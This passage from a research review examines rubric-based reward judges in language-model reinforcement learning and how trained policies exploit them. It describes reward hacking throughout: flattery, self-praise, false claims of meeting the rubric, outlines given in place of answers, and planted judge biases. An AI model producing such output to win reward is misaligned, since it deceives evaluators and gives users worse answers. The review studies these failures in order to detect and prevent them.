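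The quality of the judge probably mattered as much as the two questions. He and colleagues trained their judge on expert verdicts for individual criteria, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its agreement with experts rose from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723. In a separate comparison, when they used the untrained judge to supply the reward, the policy's party invitation became a string of redrafts, some introduced by a comment about the number of exclamation marks.

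This comparison was meant to change only the judge, so the two extra questions were presumably still in the rubric. If so, the policy openly broke both rules against this behaviour, and the weaker judge rewarded it anyway. The evidence is again a single example.

AdvancedIF also includes conversations that test whether a model stands by its earlier statements or gives in to the user, a form of sycophancy. He et al. report only a combined score for all types of multi-turn conversation, which rose from 51.0 to 56.4 after training. Neither of the extra questions concerns flattery or false agreement, so they can't explain any reduction in sycophancy.

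### Rules against praise

Moonshot AI went further and wrote rules about flattery into the rubric for its Kimi K2 model. An appendix to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) lists two strict rules and three general criteria, which cover clarity, conversational fluency, and an objective tone. The tone criterion discourages "unwarranted flattery or excessive praise" of users and what they write, along with comments about the nature of the conversation. The clarity criterion calls for "eliminating unnecessary detail", which names padding but leaves the judge to decide what is unnecessary.

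The strict rules are easier to apply. One forbids the policy from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!". The other applies to any sentence that explains why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request. This second rule covers the self-praise He and colleagues observed and most of the claims Wang and colleagues found in their policy's answers.

A judge can check for an opening compliment by reading only the first sentence, so detection should be reliable. But a response can still compliment the user in the third sentence, or agree with a mistaken user, without breaking the rule. The broader criterion on objective tone could still penalise a late compliment, but it requires more judgement and is harder to apply consistently.

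The appendix doesn't compare Kimi K2 with a version trained without these rules, so their effect is unknown. Moonshot AI also set a token budget, which directly limits the length of answers, and used a separate check for false claims of compliance. If Kimi K2 pads less or makes fewer empty claims than it otherwise would, these measures may be more responsible than the rubric. Their use also suggests that the developers didn't expect a written rule alone to be enough.

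Another approach is to write the penalties after seeing how the policy exploits the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models, or both, for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. They also studied how their policy had gamed the reward, including by sycophancy, and wrote "defence rubrics" to penalise what they found.

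Because the criteria describe behaviour that the policy has produced, the developers are more likely to know which faults matter. But they must first run some training that goes wrong and recognise the problem in the results. The first set of defence rubrics won't cover a form of flattery that emerges only later in training.

The trained model scored 5.2% higher than its base model across open-ended benchmarks. That gain came from the whole system, including thousands of other rubrics and several stages of training, so it doesn't show how much the defence rubrics contributed. A higher score also wouldn't prove that the defence rubrics worked, because a judge that favours flattery could give higher scores to a more flattering model.

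### What replaces the fault

Penalising one behaviour makes others relatively more rewarding, and some of them may be just as unwelcome. For example, Moonshot AI's rules penalise self-praise, disclaimers and hedging (such as "I might be wrong"), and its clarity criterion favours a single definite answer when the user asks for a choice. The company warns that the model may therefore overstate its certainty on ambiguous questions. Neither of the two strict rules, as published, mentions hedging, so someone who read only those rules would not predict this effect.

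This trade-off is especially awkward for sycophancy. A reader may find a confident answer as pleasing as a flattering one, and an honest reply to a mistaken user often has to express some doubt. If the rubric discourages both compliments and hedging, the easiest answer may be to firmly endorse what the user already believes. Moonshot AI doesn't report that this happened, but a test for opening compliments would not detect it.

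Huang and colleagues designed their rubrics partly to reduce the formulaic tone of AI-written text. When asked when it had felt most alive, a standard model replied that it had no feelings, while the model trained with the rubrics told a vivid story about a mountain trek. The story is better as creative writing, but if the user wanted a sincere answer, the disclaimer was more accurate, though formulaic. A criterion against formulaic disclaimers would penalise it in both cases.

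Substitutes can also be very similar to the original fault. In a second run, Wang and colleagues changed the teacher's instructions, asking it to write a complete answer and no longer telling it to maximise the rubric score. During reinforcement learning, the policy trained on these answers began to write instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the implications for performance but did neither, and the judge gave the response all 30 points.

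By the end of the run, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of the policy's answers, though some of these may have been legitimate advice. Regrading with a requirement for evidence lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. No penalty had pushed the policy into this habit, because its rubric contained no criterion against empty claims. But the case shows how easily an exploit can take another form, since a criterion that penalised only claims to meet the rubric would have missed an outline, which contains no such claims.

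Wang and colleagues wrote more comprehensive instructions for GPT-4o-mini, the independent judge of their final models. The instructions name five types of trick: addressing the grader, unsupported self-praise, plans without content, copied criteria or keywords, and mechanical repetition. They also list ten things the judge should not penalise, including headings, ordinary mistakes, and an outline whose content appears later. These exceptions are necessary because each trick resembles something a good answer might contain. However, they make the instructions much longer than a one-line criterion, and a policy trained against the instructions might exploit any of the exceptions to earn undeserved reward.

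Requiring the judge to quote evidence doesn't depend on a list of tricks. It exposed both the empty claims and the outlines because neither contained the content that the criteria asked for. It is less suited to catching padding and flattery, where the judge has to notice something extra in the answer. A padded answer usually contains the required content, so the judge can quote it accurately and award full marks. A quotation can show that a compliment is present, but not that an endorsement is insincere.

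To test whether naming a fault removes it, researchers would need to train at least two policies that differ only in the criterion, then count both the named behaviour and possible substitutes. For a rule against opening compliments, the substitutes could include compliments later in the answer, unwarranted certainty, and agreement with users who are wrong. Researchers would need to repeat the counts during training, since a substitute may take hundreds of steps to appear, and use judges or people who had no part in the reward. *AdvancedIF* compares two training runs, with and without the criteria, but reports no counts for the targeted behaviour or for anything that might have replaced it.

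## Are rubric judges harder to exploit than scalar reward models?

A fair test would train the same policy against a rubric judge and against a scalar reward model, continue well past the early gains, and have people or independent judges check the answers along the way. Gao and colleagues ran this kind of test, but only on scalar reward models. Three papers from 2025 compare rubrics with another source of reward, and one also gives a mathematical argument about where a reward most needs to be accurate.

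### Why mistakes at the top of the scale cost most

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a policy trained to raise its score from a proxy reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point. The best such policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's proxy score and β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means heavier optimisation.

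Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the starting policy's answers are spread evenly over that range, and β is 0.1. After training, the top-scoring tenth of answers make up about 63% of the policy's output, and the bottom half less than 1%. Mistakes about answers that the policy has almost stopped writing do little harm. The average true quality of the trained policy is:

average quality = ∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with both integrals running from 0 to 1

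In this formula, q(u) is the true quality, also from 0 to 1, of the answers that the proxy scores at u. With β at 0.1, a perfect proxy gives an average true quality of 0.90. A proxy that reverses the order of the worst 60% of answers gives 0.89, but one that reverses the order of the best 40% gives 0.69. In the last case, heavier optimisation first raises the average from 0.50 to about 0.70 and then lowers it towards 0.60, similar to the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

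The theorem assumes that equally good answers always get the same score, but padding and flattery can raise a score without improving the answer. The proxy's highest-scoring answers can therefore include poor ones that the judge overrated, such as those with the empty claims of compliance that Wang and colleagues found, as well as good ones in the wrong order. The remedy in *Chasing the Tail*, learning to tell excellent answers from great ones, doesn't remove the poor ones.

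### Learning from stronger models' answers

A weak policy rarely writes excellent answers, so developers who want examples have to get them from stronger models. A scalar reward model trained on answers from Google's Gemini, for example, may learn to reward Gemini's layout and phrasing, and the policy can then earn reward by copying that style without the substance.

A rubric can avoid some of this. If a strong medical answer recommends an urgent scan, a language model can turn that recommendation into a criterion, and the judge can apply it to answers written in any style. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rubrics are insensitive to irrelevant features "by design".

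That argument is more convincing for the text of the rubric than for the judge that applies it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a rubric judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random error, and the bias enters the reward however carefully the criteria are written. The criteria can also reward style. For example, one of the generated health rubrics rewards an answer for clearly separating the diagnosis, the reasoning and any disclaimers.

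In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone. The researchers score a pool of strong answers with it, take the top two, and ask GPT-4.1 to revise the rubric so that it distinguishes between them. They then rescore the pool and repeat with the new top two.

One prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two Gemini answers identify a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, a large vein behind the eyes, and each scores 18 out of 20. The revised rubric adds a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, among other changes, and the answers then score 25 and 22 out of 27.

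GPT-4.1's instructions for this step don't identify the better answer. A new criterion therefore reflects the model's judgment of which differences matter, and it can distinguish two answers without favoring the better one. The method also uses only answers from capable models, so it is unlikely to reveal a trick that only the policy in training has learned.

### What happened against a scalar baseline

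*Chasing the Tail* mainly compares rubrics with one another, but an appendix adds scalar reward models for the medical prompts. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, trained with GRPO on 5,000 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics, while the scalar models were built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4.1, with one pair per prompt from each source. GPT-4.1 also judged how often the trained policy beat Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

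| Source of reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, pairs from the starting policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Scalar model, pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Scalar model, both sets of pairs | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined on one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined on four pairs from diverse strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

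An ordinary rubric did no better than the scalar model trained on the starting policy's answers. Its win rate was 5 points lower, and its HealthBench score was about the same. Only refined rubrics had an advantage over the scalar model.

The fairest comparison is between the scalar model and the rubric that each drew on one pair of Gemini answers per prompt. The rubric led by 4.1 points on win rate and by 0.037 on HealthBench, which supports the claim that rubrics make better use of answers from other models. The best rubric drew on a larger pool, with 16 answers per prompt from a range of frontier models, and beat the best scalar model by 3.7 points on win rate. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of a difference in win rate is about 2 points, so this lead could partly be luck. The HealthBench lead is larger relative to the scores, but HealthBench is graded by rubric, which may favor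 a policy trained on rubrics.

The scalar models were also small and trained on little data. Zhang and colleagues note that others have successfully trained scalar models on answers from other models, using up to 20 million samples. They argue that this much data is rarely available in specialised fields such as medicine.

Their evidence on over-optimisation comes from longer runs in medicine and finance. Policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly in win rate and benchmark score. With rubrics refined on several diverse pairs, the decline came much later. The experiment didn't include the scalar models, so it shows that better rubrics delay over-optimisation, but not that rubrics delay it longer than scalar models do.

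Rubrics' accuracy on high-scoring answers is also only loosely linked to the quality of the policy they train. On pairs of stronger answers, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, counting ties as errors. Refining the rubrics on four pairs from Gemini raised agreement to 49.2%, while refining them on four diverse pairs raised it to only 47.9% but produced the better policy.

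### The same judge with and without a rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric rewards with a plain rating from 1 to 10 by the same judge, GPT-4o-mini. Using the same judge rules out its size as an explanation for any difference and isolates the value of giving it criteria. The paper didn't train a policy with a scalar reward model, although it is often cited as evidence against them.

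Some of that value came from the reference answers used to write the rubrics. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen policy scored 23.9% when trained on plain ratings, 31.7% when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge used a rubric based on the reference. Showing the judge a reference answer, without any rubric, was therefore enough for about two-thirds of the 12-point gain.

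Rubrics also helped without a reference. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote and applied the rubrics, the policy reached 32.7%, nearly 9 points above plain ratings. A stronger model's knowledge can't explain that gain. The judge seems to judge better when it has a list of specific requirements, even one it could have written itself.

The advantage varied with the judge. In a separate comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with four judges and generated rubrics:

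| Judge | With rubric | Plain rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

Rubrics reportedly made results more consistent across judges, but the evidence is slight, as scores span 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without. The 4.7-point gain for the smallest judge is more interesting, because developers often want a cheap judge for training. None of these figures measures exploitation. A policy could score higher because it learned more medicine from the rubric, because it learned to mention more of what rubrics tend to list, or both.

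### Checklists against two scalar models

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison with scalar models. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to list the ways an answer to each instruction could fail, based on answers of varying quality. The same model then scored new answers on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could check an item, such as the number of commas, the program's result counted for half of that item's score.

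The researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of numerical rewards. They used the checklist scores to choose the preferred answer in each pair, then repeated the process with two scalar models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion), and with the 72-billion-parameter judge working without a checklist.

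| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 (42.8) | 33.5 (36.2) |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 (50.3) | 44.8 (41.5) |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 (46.4) | 37.6 (38.1) |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 (44.4) | 28.8 (33.4) |
| 72B judge, checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 (48.4) | 36.2 (37.1) |

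The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two compare its answers to general requests with those of another model. Figures in brackets are adjusted for style on Arena-Hard and for length on AlpacaEval. The IFEval column gives the strictest score, which is the share of prompts where the answer met every instruction exactly.

Checklists did best on all three instruction-following tests. The same judge without a checklist did worse on every benchmark, and often worse than the much smaller scalar models, so the judge's size can't explain the result. The advantage also didn't depend entirely on the checking programs, since the FollowBench score without them was 73.8, still above both scalar models.

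One example suggests why the checklist helped. Of two answers to a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, one was correct and the other was a jumble of fragments from several languages. The judge gave both 100 without the checklist, but with it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. The checking program gave both answers full marks.

Skywork did better on general requests. It led by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, though adjusting for length cut that lead to 4.4. On Arena-Hard, adjusting for style widened its lead from 0.5 points to 1.9. The paper's title is therefore too strong for the results, at least outside tasks with many explicit requirements.

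IFEval checks answers with programs, which gives a rough view of surface habits. Its loose scoring ignores small extras, such as an opening line or bold type. The starting policy scored 2.5 points higher on the loose version than on the strict one. After training with Skywork, the gap was 7.8 points, which suggests that the policy had learned to add more of these extras. But the gap also grew to 4.7 points with checklists and only to 3.6 with ArmoRM, so the scalar models weren't consistently worse than checklists.

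In early experiments, the policy exploited the checklists by sometimes writing a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The same fault appeared later in Wang and colleagues' second run. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding a maximum-weight requirement to every checklist, which said that the answer must address the request directly and without excess material. They don't report training a scalar model with a comparable correction.

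Their training method also limits what a policy can exploit. The pairs of answers came from the starting policy and stayed fixed, so the policy could learn only tricks that were already in them. With reinforcement learning, it could also have learned new tricks during training.

### Confounds in the comparisons

Each of the three papers controls for something that another leaves open.

| Study | Policy trained with a scalar model | Same model behind both rewards | Test scored by a fixed key or program | Long training runs |
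|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | None | Rubrics only |
| Gunjal and colleagues | No | Yes | GPQA-Diamond | No |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Yes | Only with and without the checklist | IFEval | No |

A large rubric judge can outperform a small scalar model because of its size rather than its criteria. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained creative-writing policies with generative judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, larger ones produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the four-billion-parameter policy.

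Results are harder to interpret when the same model helps train the rewards and judges the outcome. In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labelled the preference pairs for the scalar models and picked the winners in the final test. This was a deliberate choice to keep disagreements between different models from affecting the comparison. It treats the two kinds of reward alike, but if GPT-4.1 is biased towards a certain style, both rewards can teach that style and the final test will count it as quality.

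Judges need to be compared in training runs as well as on fixed sets of answers, because the more accurate judge does not always produce the better policy. On RewardBench, a collection of labelled comparisons, Skywork chose the better answer in 89.9% of the harder chat cases, compared with 80.7% for the checklist judge. But the policy trained with checklists did better than the one trained with Skywork on several benchmarks.

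A policy can score higher on a rubric while giving worse answers. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted-sum rubric raised the policy's coverage of the criteria by 5 points while its answers became much less appropriate. When judges compared answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs and another in nearly all.

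### Comparisons that look at exploitation more directly

*Echo-N1* (2025) compared a generative reward model for empathetic conversation with WorldPM, a scalar model, during reinforcement learning. Training with the scalar model led to what the researchers call severe reward hacking, while training with the generative model stayed stable and its reward grew steadily. This is more direct evidence than a benchmark score, but reward can also grow steadily when a model is exploiting its judge, so someone has to judge the conversations independently to tell whether they improved. The generative judge was also built specifically for empathy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written criteria.

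The difference almost disappears in online shopping, where a model decides whether a product matches a search. *SHE* (2025) tested both kinds of reward on 13,000 samples. The scalar model raised the macro F1 score (an average of accuracy measures across categories) by 0.27 points to 77.31, and the generative model by 0.62 to 77.66. Relevance decisions leave little room for padding or a persuasive tone, so this result is weak evidence about open-ended answers.

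Over-optimisation does occur with generative judges. Raychev and colleagues used a design like Gao's. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model, and they trained smaller judges on its preferences between stories. The policy wrote new pairs of stories throughout training, so it could exploit the smaller judge's mistakes. They rated the results on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into a single number.

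A policy trained with a four-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict reached a peak score of 803 from the gold judge, then fell to 501 by step 460. Training had raised the smaller judge's accuracy on fixed pairs from 60.0% to 83.2%, but the policy that used its untrained version scored slightly higher at the same step, at 542.

Judges that gave only a verdict led to a higher peak than reasoning judges in seven of eight matched comparisons, although the reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. This counts against the idea that written reasoning makes a reward harder to exploit, but the two types of judge were also trained differently. The gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning and was trained by the same method as the verdict-only judges, which may have favoured them. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

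*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that when a model is trained with a rubric reward, the quality of its output on tasks unlike those used in training rises and then falls, as Gao and colleagues described for scalar reward models.

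## How do trained models exploit the judge's mistakes?

Researchers can check whether a policy's rising training score reflects real improvement by having a better judge grade the same answers against the same rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues did this throughout training, in medicine and science, and tracked individual criteria as well as total scores.

### A weak judge and a strong one

The researchers trained the main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four times, on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. The other settings stayed the same. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers at regular intervals, but their grades did not affect the reward.

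To choose the training judges, the researchers had several candidate judges grade answers from the untrained policy and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of the reference judges. The table shows errors as a share of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
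| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All four judges were too lenient more often than too strict. Leniency is more dangerous in training because it teaches the policy to write more answers that don't deserve credit, whereas excessive strictness withholds deserved rewards. Size was a poor guide to accuracy, since GPT-OSS-20B did almost as well as a model six times as large, and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge did far worse than either.

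### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts in each domain. They looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint, and asked how many of those new credits the reference judges rejected. The exploitation rate is:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject / weight of all new credits

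Suppose that between steps 100 and 125 the training judge newly credits four criteria, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three reference judges reject the criteria weighted 3 and 1, two of the three reject the one weighted 4, and all three accept the one weighted 2. The exploitation rate is (3 + 1) / 10, or 40%. It would be 80% if two votes were enough for a rejection, so requiring unanimity lowers the estimate.

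With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, gave about seven times as many false credits in total as GPT-OSS-120B.

These percentages describe only new credits. A policy keeps most of what it learned earlier, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of its score is false. *Rubric Dropout* uses a related measure, the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects.

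The rate's level is also harder to interpret than its direction. A policy's answers vary from one checkpoint to the next, so the judge would newly credit some criteria even if the policy had stopped learning, and some of those credits would be wrong. The steady 15% to 28% under the strong judge may consist largely of these ordinary errors. Even a rising rate can be partly unrelated to exploitation, because false credits make up a larger share of new credits when real improvements become rarer.

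The total scores are separate evidence that the weak judge misled the policy. In medicine, the reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The score from GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, peaked at or near the end of training, so a developer watching only that score would have seen no reason to stop training earlier.

Scores on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge started at 0.214, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. That is a loss of about a fifth of its gain, although the researchers report a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Training with the weak judge still improved the policy overall on this test, but the last 250 of the 450 steps brought no further improvement.

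Larger policies also exploited the weak judge. The researchers repeated the medical run with that judge, using Qwen policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both earned higher scores from the reference judges than the smaller policy did, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

These results depend on the accuracy of the reference judges. Against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each domain, each reference judge had a macro F1 score of 79 to 81, where 100 is perfect agreement. GPT-OSS-120B did as well, scoring just over 80 in both domains, so the reference judges aren't necessarily right when they reject a credit it gave. The evidence that GPT-4o-mini gives credit wrongly is stronger, because it scored only 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. But its gap from the other judges is much smaller when measured against expert verdicts than against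 the reference judges. None of the answers the experts graded came from a policy trained against a rubric judge.

The researchers also trained only one policy in each configuration, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. The rise under the weak judge appeared in both domains and at all three sizes, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, though the exact percentages could differ in a second run.

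### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 false credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the reference judges' explanations, then wrote one sentence explaining why the training judge was wrong. A smaller model sorted the sentences into three types. The examples in the table are invented and concern a question about taking ibuprofen.

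| Error | Share of false credits | Criterion | What the answer states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Advises the reader to stop taking ibuprofen and see a doctor if their stools turn black | "See a doctor if your stools turn black." |
| Counting implied content as stated | 34.6% | States that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach | "Take ibuprofen with food." |
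| Accepting a related topic for the precise claim | 29.4% | States that ibuprofen can weaken the protective effect of low-dose aspirin | "Ibuprofen can interact with other medicines." |

In the first example, the reader might keep taking the tablets while waiting for an appointment. In the second, readers who already know about the stomach will understand the advice, but those who don't won't get the explanation they need. The third answer is true of many medicines, so a policy that learns to add such a sentence to every answer about tablets could earn credit on many prompts without learning any drug interactions.

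The most common specific mistake, overlooking one of two required conditions, accounted for 32.9% of all false credits. The judges made this mistake thousands of times even though the grading template prohibits it.

The mix of error types hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges and both domains. Training seems to have produced more of the mistakes the judges were already making. If that holds elsewhere, developers could learn much about a judge's weaknesses by checking its verdicts before training. However, the three types are broad enough that a new kind of exploit could still fit into one of them. The classification also assumes that the reference judges were right, and one of them, GPT-5.4, wrote the diagnoses.

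### A signal for when to stop

Running three frontier models on every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They found the "self-internalization gap", which measures how far the policy's ordinary answers are from those it would write if it could see the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy found each answer, first with the rubric in view and then with the prompt alone. Since a long answer is less probable than a short one, they averaged the logarithm of the probability over the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words):

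gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

If the average is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −1.0 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.2. The policy has become more likely to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it writes with it. With its sign reversed, the gap is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy's output distributions with and without the rubric.

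The method works only if answers written with the rubric in view stay good. Otherwise, the gap could close because those answers got worse. The researchers checked this in both runs with the weak judge. In medicine, the reference judges scored the rubric-guided answers between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric.

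Within each run, the gap and the reference judges' score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that climb early and then flatten will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the highest reference score. Under the weak judge, both peaks fell in the middle of training, but the training judge's score gave no sign of this.

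Mahmoud and colleagues estimate that, across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lowered the reference score by at most 0.13% compared with stopping at the best possible moment. Stopping where the training judge's score peaked would have lowered it by 0.45% to 1.81%. The difference is small, and the main benefit for a developer may be knowing when further training wastes money.

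The signal requires a rubric but no judge. Its target is the answers the policy writes when given the rubric, so a developer can't use it to detect that the rubric leaves out something important. Such omissions are a separate cause of reward hacking, one that Mahmoud and colleagues found even with the strong judge.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Nobody chose the mistakes that GPT-4o-mini made, and several kinds of error were at work at once, so these runs can't show what a single weakness does. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers decide what the judge's weakness will be. One judge scores each answer against the rubric, and a second checks for a feature that has nothing to do with the rubric. The policy learns from the combined score:

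reward = clean score + α × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α, the size of the bonus, was 0.5 in the main experiments. A mediocre answer with a clean score of 0.55 and the favoured feature therefore receives 1.05, more than the 0.95 an excellent answer receives without it. The researchers record the clean score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the reward rises but the clean score doesn't.

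They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, instruction following (VerInstruct) and health conversations (HealthBench). On each set they tried four biases: toward particular words or phrases, a warm and polite tone, a rigid three-part format, and self-praise. Six of the eight settings led to reward hacking. The table gives the step at which hacking began and the trained policy's score on a test of the same skill (IFBench for instruction following, HealthBench for health).

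| Task | Favoured feature | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Polite tone | Never | – | – |
| Health | Polite tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular phrases | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
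| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Health | Three-part format | Never | – | – |

One table in the paper pairs step 460 with the wrong bias, but its other tables match the steps given here. The researchers counted hacking as starting when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. The combinations gave similar starting steps for most settings, but for the three-part format they ranged from step 301 to step 443.

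The odds ratio helps explain why the policy took so much longer to find some biases. It compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before hacking began. A value of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a lower value means it was more common in poor answers. On each set of tasks, hacking started earlier for biases with higher ratios. A polite closing remark often accompanies a good health answer, so ordinary training already makes it more common and the policy soon earns the bonus. Self-praise tended to accompany poor answers, so the bonus had to outweigh a lower clean score.

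Three settings on each set of tasks are too few to establish a rule. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how often the policy produces the feature, which may matter just as much. The researchers suspect that the two exceptions never led to hacking because polite phrases are rare in instruction following and rigid formats are rare in health answers. The size of the bonus also mattered. For the favoured phrases in health answers, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

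A policy can find a weakness and still be slow to exploit it fully. In most settings the habit spread rapidly once hacking had begun. The share of health answers with the favoured phrases, for example, rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. But the three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, however large the bonus was. When asked directly to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B managed the words every time, the tone and the self-praise at least 95% of the time, and the format only 66% of the time. The policy seems to exploit a feature more slowly for a while if it finds that feature hard to write, although this explanation is based on a single slow case.

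### What the planted biases cost

Self-praise appeared last and did the most harm. Before training, the policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with the clean score alone raised this to 47.4, while adding a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On the instruction test, the score started at 31.7, rose to 33.3 with clean training, and fell to 23.7 with the bonus. A developer who checked the policy at step 400 and found nothing wrong would have missed the most harmful exploit on both sets of tasks.

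A general test could also have missed the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to varied requests, the policy trained on instructions with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the one trained without the bonus. The researchers suggest that the comparing model may reward some of the same features as the biased judge.

CHERRL makes reward hacking easy to observe because its biases are artificial. The bonus is worth half the clean score's range, and the second judge looks specifically for the favoured feature. Real biases are usually smaller, less consistent and mixed with others. The clean score also comes from a model. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from that model's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment shows how a policy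 responds to a bias of known size, but not how often rubric judges have such biases.

### Which real weakness comes first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied mistakes that judges already make. Their judges compared answers to maths problems with the correct solution, and some accepted replies with no mathematics in them, such as a bare claim to be right. The researchers wanted to predict which of 14 such tricks a policy would use first.

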